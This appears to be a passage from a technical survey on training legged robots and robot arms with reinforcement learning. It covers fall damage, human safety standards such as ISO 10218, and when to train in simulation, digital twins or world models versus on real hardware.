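
$$E = mgh,$$

where $m$ is the robot's mass, $g$ is the acceleration of gravity and $h$ is the height of its centre of mass. For the 12.7-kilogram A1, with its weight 25 centimetres up, this gives 31 joules. The Berkeley robot gives about 67 joules if its weight sits at half its height. A 42-kilogram humanoid 1.4 metres tall gives about 290, or more than nine times as much as the A1.

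In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a life-size humanoid of that weight. Without protection, one or two falls during fast movement caused severe hardware failure. With pads made of a material that is soft in normal use but stiffens on impact, the robot took more than thirty falls without visible damage. Some of the researchers work for the robot's manufacturer, so an independent test would be useful, but the difference is large.

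Their tests on separate parts suggest why the pads work. When a 5-kilogram weight fell from 1 metre, a 12-millimetre pad reduced the peak force from 86.8 to 11.2 kilonewtons. The team also dropped joints repeatedly onto concrete from the same height. Bare joints failed after about 20 drops, with jammed gears or bent structures, and damaged the concrete. Padded joints still worked after more than 40 drops and left no visible marks on the concrete.

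After thirty falls without damage, the true damage rate could still be almost 10% per fall. At that rate, about 40 of 437 falls would cause damage. This kind of padding makes occasional falls tolerable for a full-size humanoid, but the evidence doesn't yet show that such a robot could learn to walk from random weights.

How a robot falls also matters. *SafeFall* (2025) trained a policy to protect a humanoid during a fall. In simulation, the policy reduced peak joint torque by 78.4% and peak contact force by 68.3%, compared with letting the walking policy keep running through the impact. Two robots with equal fall counts could therefore undergo very different forces. Reporting peak force or motor torque alongside the fall count would be useful, and many robots can estimate torque from motor current.

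### Who was at risk

The people at risk in the walking experiments were mostly the researchers who handled the robots. The papers on the Minitaur, the A1 and the Open Ant mention no injuries, but they also don't mention anyone keeping a record of injuries or close calls.

The number of manual resets roughly measures this exposure, because each reset usually brings a person within reach of the robot. Ha and colleagues cut manual resets to save labour, which also meant that people had to approach the robot less often. At each of the 30 interruptions in the FIND run, someone had to reach into the arm's workspace.

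Larger robots are more dangerous. Liao and colleagues warn that full-size humanoids, with joint torques of around 300 newton-metres, can severely injure people nearby. Handling one takes two or three people and a crane-like frame, so more people are also close enough to be hurt. The team's own robot needed only one operator indoors.

The safety standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, whose current edition dates from 2025. One part covers the robot and the other covers the installation, including the tool, the workpiece and the space around them. The standard requires a risk assessment and, where people could be hurt, protective measures such as a fence with a gate that stops the robot when it opens. When someone has to work inside the fence while the robot moves under manual control, the usual speed limit is 250 millimetres per second, and the person holds a switch that stops the robot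 if they release it or squeeze it hard. At that speed, the arm moves 7.5 centimetres during a reaction time of 0.3 seconds.

People and robots may also share a space without a fence. The 2025 edition brought in the rules for this from an earlier technical specification. One option is to limit the robot's force and pressure on each part of the body. Another is to monitor the distance to the nearest person and keep it above

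$$S = v_h\,(t_r + t_s) + v_r\, t_r + d_s + m,$$

where $v_h$ is the person's speed, $t_r$ the system's reaction time, $t_s$ the robot's stopping time, $v_r$ its speed towards the person, $d_s$ its stopping distance and $m$ a margin for measurement errors. Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres per second. The arm is moving at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 to stop, and travels 15 centimetres while stopping. The minimum distance is then 89 centimetres plus the margin.

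The parts that enforce such limits must be reliable. A common requirement is PL d, a level that means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Proving this only by running the parts without a dangerous failure would take about three million hours, or more than 340 years. Engineers instead establish it through duplicate circuits, self-checks and known failure rates of components. There is no comparable evidence for a neural network in training, so the protection for people must work whatever the policy does.

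ISO 10218 is written for industrial robots, so many laboratory experiments are outside its scope. It also suits an arm much better than a walking robot, which may fall on someone when it stops. But a laboratory training an industrial arm could use the standard's measures to restrict where and how fast the arm practises, without changing the learning algorithm.

### What the "no simulator" systems took from a simulator

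In most of these systems, the task policy learned entirely on the physical robot, but simulation often helped in other ways. The table separates three uses of simulation: practicing the task, developing safety helpers, and design work.

| System | Task practice in a simulator | Safety helpers from a simulator | Design and testing in a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haarnoja and colleagues, Minitaur | None | None; a person reset the robot | Tested the learning algorithm |
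| Ha and colleagues, Minitaur | None | None; engineers wrote the stand-up routine | Analysis only, including fall counts |
| Smith and colleagues, A1 | None | Reset policy borrowed from an earlier project | Tuned damping and compared joint limits, smoothing and algorithms |
| Wu and colleagues, A1 and three other robots | None | None | No tuning on simulated copies reported; the algorithm came from work on simulated tasks and video games |
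| Yang and colleagues, A1 | None for two tasks; first stage of training for two-leg balancing | Recovery controller tuned in simulation | Tested the look-ahead and compared methods |
| Lupu and colleagues, Open Ant with SARSA(λ) | None | None | Chose the algorithm's settings |
| Lupu and colleagues, Open Ant with Soft Actor-Critic | None | None | Checked layer normalisation and reward scale |

Smith and colleagues list zero simulated steps and zero simulated hours for the A1 in their own comparison of systems. These figures are accurate for the data that trained the walking policy, which is all they count, but they leave out a simulator's contribution. The same row lists the robot's resets as "learned", and the robot learned them in a simulator.

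Doing the design work in simulation may have saved the robot from even more wear and damage. The paper compares at least ten versions of the set-up in simulation, with ten random starts each, for a total of over 100 simulated runs, compared with eight on the physical robot. At 20 minutes a run, doing them all on hardware would have taken more than 33 hours. Some versions, such as one without joint limits and one with too little damping, could also have broken the robot. The walking result is still real, but the eight physical runs were only part of the trial and error behind it.

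Ha and colleagues have a stronger claim to independence from simulators, since they used simulation only for analysis. However, all their evidence about preventing falls comes from simulation.

Wu and colleagues also used no simulated practice and no reset policy. They started from an existing version of Dreamer and used the same settings on all four robots, which left little room for tuning to any one machine. But Dreamer was first developed on simulated tasks and games, where a failed run wasted only computing time. Almost every modern learning algorithm has a similar history, so it would be too strict to disqualify a hardware experiment for it. Simulation contributes more directly when a recovery controller is tuned on a simulated copy of the robot, because that controller acts when the robot is about to fall.

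Yang and colleagues' policy runs on top of a conventional controller, which also relies on simplified physics equations, though not on a full simulator. The controller is partly responsible for the low fall counts, so we can't use those counts to predict how often a network that controls the joints directly would fall.

The simulator for the Open Ant was fairly simple to build. Lupu and colleagues measured joint stiffness by putting one of the robot's legs on a kitchen scale, pushing it down in small steps and reading off the force. They measured friction by tilting a plate of the floor material. Their model left out a short delay in the cheaper motors, and they had to adjust its contact settings to stop jittering feet from sliding the virtual robot along. Even so, the SARSA(λ) settings they picked in simulation worked on the real robot.

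## Deciding whether a simulator is needed

Most of the robots that learned to walk on hardware still relied on a simulator for something, even if it was only to tune a setting or train a reset policy. A team planning a new project therefore has to choose which work to do in simulation and which on the robot. Researchers disagree about how to divide the work partly because they use different machines, and someone with a $500 walking robot can accept risks that someone with a full-size humanoid cannot.

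### The case for simulating first

Learning from scratch on a real system is "likely to be highly unsafe and time-consuming", according to As and colleagues. It also wastes hardware time on exploration that could happen in simulation. Early in training, a policy's mistakes are mostly crude, such as leaning too far or lifting two legs at the wrong moment, and a simulator reproduces these well enough to teach the policy to avoid them.

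Simulated experience is also fast to collect. Smith and colleagues, who argue for training on hardware, cite a project that gave ANYmal, a four-legged robot, 80 hours of simulated practice in 20 minutes by running many copies at once. Their own A1 robot took the same 20 minutes to learn a simpler skill, and it fell on a real floor while learning. Some skills can't be learned without the speed of simulation. A robot hand needed 13,000 years of simulated experience to learn to solve a Rubik's cube.

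This practice takes little effort only once the simulator exists, and its quality depends on the task. As and colleagues say that simulators are more accurate for walking than for tasks with complicated contact or camera images. Their own robot arm had trouble lifting the cube mainly because the simulator lacked details of how the gripper touches it and because the rendered images differed from the real ones. They also say that the race car's tyre friction and drifting are hard to model.

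### The case for training on the robot

Smith and colleagues object that a simulator contains only the situations somebody thought to include. Their A1 robot learned to cross bark mulch, which few engineers would have thought to simulate and which is hard to simulate anyway.

Javed and colleagues add that training a policy on the robot it will run on avoids any mismatch between training and deployment. When they trained a Pong policy on one joystick robot and ran it on another, it moved the paddle towards the ball but narrowly missed. They expect a simulator to differ from a real robot more than two copies of the same robot differ from each other.

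That is probably true, but a team can vary friction, weight and motor strength across thousands of simulated robots so that the policy learns to tolerate differences. The Pong policy was trained on only one body, so its training didn't prepare it for another. Javed and colleagues suggest using their platform to compare policies trained in simulation, from human data and directly on the robot, but they haven't yet done so.

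Simulators also tend to leave out timing. A typical simulator pauses while the learning program chooses an action, but a real robot keeps moving. On the joystick robot, about 165 milliseconds pass between a change on the screen and the joystick's response, not counting the time a large network needs to choose an action. Lupu and colleagues found that the Open Ant's learning performance could vary with the computer that ran the algorithm.

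These arguments show that a robot should do some of its learning where it will be used, but not that it should start there from random weights. Most falls early in training teach the robot nothing specific to a surface such as mulch or to its own hardware, so they don't need to happen there.

Researchers who combine simulation with hardware training reason this way. The robot learns in the simulator what is common to all robots of its type, and a short period of training on hardware corrects the rest. The arm used by As and colleagues needed only about ten minutes of hardware training. However, a team must build both a simulator and a safe hardware set-up, and careless training on hardware can make the robot unlearn what it learned in the simulator.

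### Why the best simulated policy came sixth

The Open Ant directly tests how far to trust a simulator's scores. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies in simulation, each for the equivalent of about 13 hours. They picked ten whose simulated speeds were spread evenly between 13 and 23 centimetres per second, then ran each on the physical robot for ten minutes without further training. The fastest in simulation came sixth on the robot, and some of the slower ones kept getting tangled in the cable.

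One ten-minute run per policy is too little to establish an exact ranking. The team also hadn't varied the simulator's physics during training, which might have made the scores more reliable. But there is a general reason to distrust the top score in a large search. Suppose that a policy's simulated speed is

$$s = v + e,$$

where $v$ is its real speed and $e$ is the simulator's error for that policy. Suppose also that $v$ and $e$ vary independently between policies, each with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres per second. The best of 2,304 simulated scores will then be nearly 10 centimetres per second above the average, and about half of that excess will be error. Searching through more policies makes the winner's error larger.

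Testing the ten candidates took 100 minutes of robot time, which is a small price for not having to rely on the simulated ranking.

Training is also a search, so it can exploit errors in the simulated physics even when no one is choosing between finished policies. Early simulated Ants, for example, slid along by jittering their feet. To check for this error, Lupu and colleagues sent rapid back-and-forth commands to the virtual joints and watched whether the body drifted. They adjusted the simulated contact until the drift stopped. Any team can run this check before training.

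A jittering Ant is harmless, but a policy trained in simulation can also learn dangerous behavior. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot hand in simulation to push a ball. Without any constraint, the policy learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball in a way that worked only with the simulator's contact physics. On the real robot, this behavior would have been worse than the small, clumsy movements of an untrained policy with tight limits.

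### Practising in simulation without inventing new movements

Yu and colleagues' answer, called SCORE, is to let the simulator choose among movements the robot already makes but not invent new ones. They first train a base policy on demonstrations recorded with the real robot. This policy is a network that turns what the robot senses, $o$, and a list of random numbers, $z$, into an action:

$$a = \pi_{\text{base}}(o, z).$$

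Different values of $z$ give different actions, such as a slow grasp or a quick one. The base policy then stays fixed while a second policy learns in simulation to pick the values of $z$ that lead to success. DSRL does the same on real robots. SCORE also allows a small correction to the resulting action, which loosens the constraint slightly but gives the fingers more precision.

A more common way to keep a policy close to real behaviour is to penalise it for differing from the base policy, but this also discourages it from correcting bad habits. If the base policy grasps slowly 95% of the time and quickly 5% of the time, always grasping quickly counts as a big change, even though the robot has done it before. Yu and colleagues tried several penalty sizes on a cube-pinching task. The policy learned a dangerous strategy when the penalty was weak and kept the base policy's mistakes when it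 was very strong. With the best penalty in between, the policy succeeded 60% of the time on the real robot, compared with 30% for the base policy and 100% for SCORE.

Across eight tasks with a many-fingered hand, SCORE raised the average success rate from 37.8% to 89.9% without any practice on the real robot between the demonstrations and the test. The best alternative reached 59.5%. SCORE also finished the tasks in 36.8% fewer steps than the base policy.

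The method can't teach a movement that is missing from the demonstrations. A policy trained to grasp bottles sometimes pinched the bottle's neck, so it could learn in simulation to pick up a carrot, and its success rate rose from 22% to 67%. A policy trained on cups never pinched anything, and practice in simulation couldn't teach it to.

Demonstrations that included mistakes were useful for the same reason. Yu and colleagues trained two base policies for the cube task on equal amounts of data, one with only good grasps and the other with some deliberate misses and drops followed by recoveries. The two performed about equally well at first, but after practice in simulation the first succeeded 40% of the time and the second 100%. A person had staged the failures gently on the real robot, and the repeated practice then took place in the simulator.

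The constraint helps with safety but doesn't guarantee it, because it applies to one action at a time, and a series of familiar actions can still end with the hand pushing a cup off the table. The main results measure success and speed, so they don't show how many collisions the constraint prevented.

### Digital twins

A *digital twin* is a simulator built to match one particular robot and workspace. *TwinRL* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds one from a smartphone video, and reconstructing the scene takes about ten minutes.

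A block-insertion experiment shows why a robot might need a simulator. Researchers trained a policy on 30 demonstrations from one part of the table, then let it practise on the real robot in another part. After 40,000 steps, or about two hours, it still wasn't earning reward consistently. When they added 30 demonstrations for the unfamiliar part, generated in a digital twin (a simulated copy of the setup), the policy succeeded there 62.5% of the time before any practice on the real robot.

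The full method also trains the policy in the twin and finds the starting positions where it fails most. A person then concentrates on helping the real robot from those positions. Across four tasks, the robot needed about 20 minutes of real practice to approach 100% success, at least 30% less time than earlier methods. In repeated tests after training, it averaged 95% success.

One of their experiments is relevant to whether simulated failures can teach a robot about real ones. Before training the real robot on a block-insertion task, they filled the replay buffer with different mixtures of attempts from the digital twin.

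| Attempts from the twin | Steps of real training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 90% |
| 20 successes | 3,500 | 100% |
| 20 successes, 20 failures | 4,500 | 90% |
| 20 successes, 40 failures | 7,000 | 70% |

Xu and colleagues had expected the twin's failures to help. They suggest that these failures were random and unlike the ones that matter on the real robot. This is likely, because the twin moves objects along set paths with simplified collision shapes and doesn't calculate the forces between them. It can show a block in the wrong place, but not how the block jams. Simulated falls should be more informative for a walking robot, since gravity and body weight matter more in a fall than fine details of friction.

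*TwinBridge* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a digital twin with a full physics simulator to train an arm for laboratory work, such as loading a tube into a centrifuge and attaching a pipette tip. The twin supplies a starting policy and helps to produce the reward. The simulator tracks exactly when the gripper has secured the tube and how far the tube has gone in. A network learns to recognise these stages from images, using labels from the simulator and a small number of real images labelled by people.

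The robot receives a reward for each stage only once, and for depth only when the tube goes deeper than before. Otherwise, it could collect reward indefinitely by pulling the tube out and pushing it back in.

Starting from a policy learned in simulation, the robot averaged 98% success after at most 25 minutes of real practice per task, with a person correcting it. Without that starting policy, it averaged 92%. These figures come from the last ten attempts at each of five tasks, so the difference is 49 successes against 46 out of 50, which could be chance. The effect on speed is clearer, since the robot reached 80% success sooner on every task with the starting policy. On tube pickup, it took 3.9 minutes instead of 9.2.

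A similar method with neither the starting policy nor the detailed reward reached 44%. The reward therefore seems to have contributed more than the starting policy, although the real images also helped. The 25 minutes also do not include the work of building the twins. That work makes more sense for a laboratory that will use the same bench for years than for a single task.

### Practising in predicted video

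Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, replace the physics program with a world model. One network predicts what the robot's cameras will see if it carries out a proposed series of movements. Another looks at each predicted image and estimates how far along the task is. The score for a proposal is

$$A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} V(\hat o_{t+k}) - V(o_t),$$

where $V$ is the estimated progress, $o_t$ is the current image, and $\hat o_{t+1}$ to $\hat o_{t+H}$ are the predicted ones. If progress is now 0.40 and averages 0.46 over the predicted images, the proposal scores 0.06. The policy, a vision-language-action model, learns which movements score well without carrying them out.

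The table compares RISE with the model it started from, and with Recap applied to the same model and recordings. The figures are success rates on a real two-armed robot.

| Task | Starting model | Recap | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting bricks from a moving conveyor | 35% | 50% | 85% |
| Packing a backpack | 30% | 40% | 85% |
| Closing a box | 35% | 60% | 95% |

These are large gains, but RISE still depends on real experience. Its recordings include demonstrations, human corrections, and the robot's own successes and failures. Each imagined attempt starts from a recorded moment and continues for at most two series of movements, because the errors in predicted video build up. In one test on the brick task, the policy did best when 60% of its training data was recorded and 40% imagined. When only 10% was recorded, its success rate fell to 5%.

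The method also requires a lot of computing. Training the video model took about seven days on 16 powerful processors, and adapting it to a task took another three days on eight. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method replaces physical demands with computing demands.

### Whether a world model can warn of a new kind of failure

RISE complicates the question of whether a world model counts as a simulator, because its model learns from large collections of other robots' recordings before its own robot makes any attempts. But those recordings came from real machines, and nobody programmed gravity or hard floors into the model.

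Practice inside such a model causes no damage, so it makes sense to count the model as a simulator when planning where the robot will practice. But it should be treated as a set of recordings when judging which dangers it can predict, because Yang and colleagues say it can make physically implausible predictions in rare situations, and serious accidents are rare.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* shows how a robot can use a world model to avoid failures missing from the model's training data. Its method, UNISafe, measures how uncertain the model is about each prediction and treats predictions whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold as possible failures. A backup policy learns to steer away from these as well as from known failures. The paper tests the method on the game of Jenga, where most of the ways the tower can fall never appear in training.

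The model can therefore be used to detect unfamiliar situations, but not to judge whether they are dangerous. If the threshold flagged 1% of harmless predictions, a robot acting 20 times a second would get a false alarm every five seconds on average. A model can also assign high confidence to a wrong prediction. These warnings are useful for protecting a Jenga tower, but they shouldn't be the only safeguard when a robot works near people.

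### Questions that decide the choice

A rough estimate of the damage from a training run is

$$D = N f\,(1-p)\,C,$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts on the real robot, $f$ is the fraction that become dangerous, $p$ is the fraction of those that some protection stops in time, and $C$ is the average cost of one that gets through. Take 600 attempts at inserting a part, of which 5% go dangerously wrong. If a force limit catches 99% of these and a bent part costs $20, the expected damage is $6. Building a simulator to avoid that would be a waste of money.

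The formula works only if the worst failure can be undone. The cost of a broken robot leg can be averaged over 600 attempts, but a serious injury to a person has no price to average. If the worst failure is irreversible, the team has to make it physically impossible during training or keep that stage of learning off the hardware. The team should ask whether the worst failure can be undone before asking the other questions, because a good answer to any of them can't make up for a bad answer to this one.

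Next, the team should ask what can stop a failure once it begins. A force limit inside a fast controller can stop an arm from pressing too hard. A person can stop a slow movement but usually not a fall. If nothing can stop the failure, $p$ is zero and the only protection is to make attempts rarer or gentler.

The number of attempts matters because even mild wear adds up. A robot may need an hour of practice to learn to insert a connector and 20 minutes to learn a simple gait, so hardware alone can be enough for such skills. If a skill needs years of experience, a simulator or some other source of practice is necessary, even if each attempt is harmless.

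The more accurately a simulator models a task, the more of the learning can happen in simulation. Skills like walking on a firm floor transfer fairly well to the real robot, but those involving jamming, wiping, soft materials or skidding tyres don't. Before training a policy, a team can get an indication of how well the simulator fits its task by running the same few movements on the virtual and the real robot and comparing the results.

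A simulator is only one source of a prior policy. A person can record 20 demonstrations for an arm in an afternoon, or the team can adapt someone else's trained model. Neither may be possible for a new walking robot, because nobody can demonstrate balance by hand. This is probably why simulators remain so common for legged robots.

The table applies these questions to three cases.

| Question | Small quadruped on foam | Arm inserting a connector | Full-size humanoid or car near people |
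|---|---|---|---|
| Can the worst failure be undone? | Usually, with a repair | Yes, with a new part | No |
| Can anything stop it in time? | Rarely, but the foam softens it | Yes, a force limit | Not reliably |
| How much real practice from scratch? | Under an hour | A few hours, with demonstrations | Too much to risk |
| Can a simulator model it? | Well on firm ground, badly on mulch | Movement well, jamming badly | Balance fairly well, grip and people badly |
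| Is there another prior? | Seldom | Demonstrations or a pretrained model | Few for balance, some for driving |

### A small quadruped on foam

Here a simulator is useful but not necessary for safety. The team should use one to choose the joint limits, damping and learning settings. The team can then train the gait on hardware from random weights, as Smith and colleagues did.

If the manufacturer already supplies a good simulator and the robot will walk on firm ground, training the gait in simulation first is easier. Training from scratch on hardware makes more sense for a home-made robot that nobody has modelled, for a surface like mulch, or for research into learning itself. Even then, settings from simulation need a cautious first trial, because some, like the A1's default pose, are wrong for the real robot.

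The foam, protective shell, joint limits and tilt rule should stay in place after the robot has learned to walk. Lupu and colleagues saw occasional runs, both in simulation and on hardware, in which a robot that could already walk had its reward suddenly fall to almost nothing before recovering. They don't know what causes this.

### An arm inserting a connector

Contact is the hard part of this task and the part simulators model worst. The arm should therefore learn the insertion on hardware, starting from demonstrations or a pretrained model. HIL-SERL trained a robot this way to insert a memory card in an hour and a half, without a simulator.

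A digital twin can still help with everything before contact. It can generate approach motions from parts of the table that the demonstrations missed and label progress for the reward. TwinRL's results suggest leaving the twin's failed insertions out of the replay buffer unless the team has checked that they resemble real ones. If the connector is always in the same place, the twin probably isn't worth building.

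The fast controller should permanently enforce the force limit and a small workspace. A few dozen spare connectors are a sensible precaution, because plastic housings wear and a worn one changes the task. Protecting people requires a separate fence or distance monitor.

### A full-size humanoid, or a car, near people

On current evidence, humanoid robots need a simulator or an equally capable prior policy before their first attempt on real hardware. Lupu and colleagues considered a humanoid for their platform but rejected it because resetting it after each fall, which is trivial in simulation, would be burdensome in a laboratory. With a full-size humanoid, the fall itself is also dangerous. Hardware trials of faster methods such as STRIDE could change this conclusion for smaller humanoids, but not for those large enough to crush someone.

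The simulator should cover the whole skill, with friction, weight and delay varied widely, as well as the recovery policy and the controller that brings the robot to a safe stop. A high score in simulation is not enough to approve any of these. Several candidates should be tested physically in an empty space, with the humanoid padded and attached to a crane, or the car driven at low speed on a closed track.

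Much of the early hardware work should be measurement rather than exploration. For example, the team can measure how a car brakes on several surfaces, including wet leaves, with nobody nearby, then use the results to correct the simulator and train again.

The robot can then continue learning on hardware, but only in small steps and with people out of reach. The humanoid could adjust a short list of numbers that describe its surroundings, as Robot Trains Robot did, while most of the policy stays fixed. The car could keep its new policy close to one with a long record of safe driving.

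The robot should stop exploring when people are present. It can record data for later training, but it should run a fixed policy that has already passed its tests. Even then, a speed limit and a separate system that stops the robot when someone comes too close should stay active, because a policy that is safe around simulated people may not be safe around real ones.
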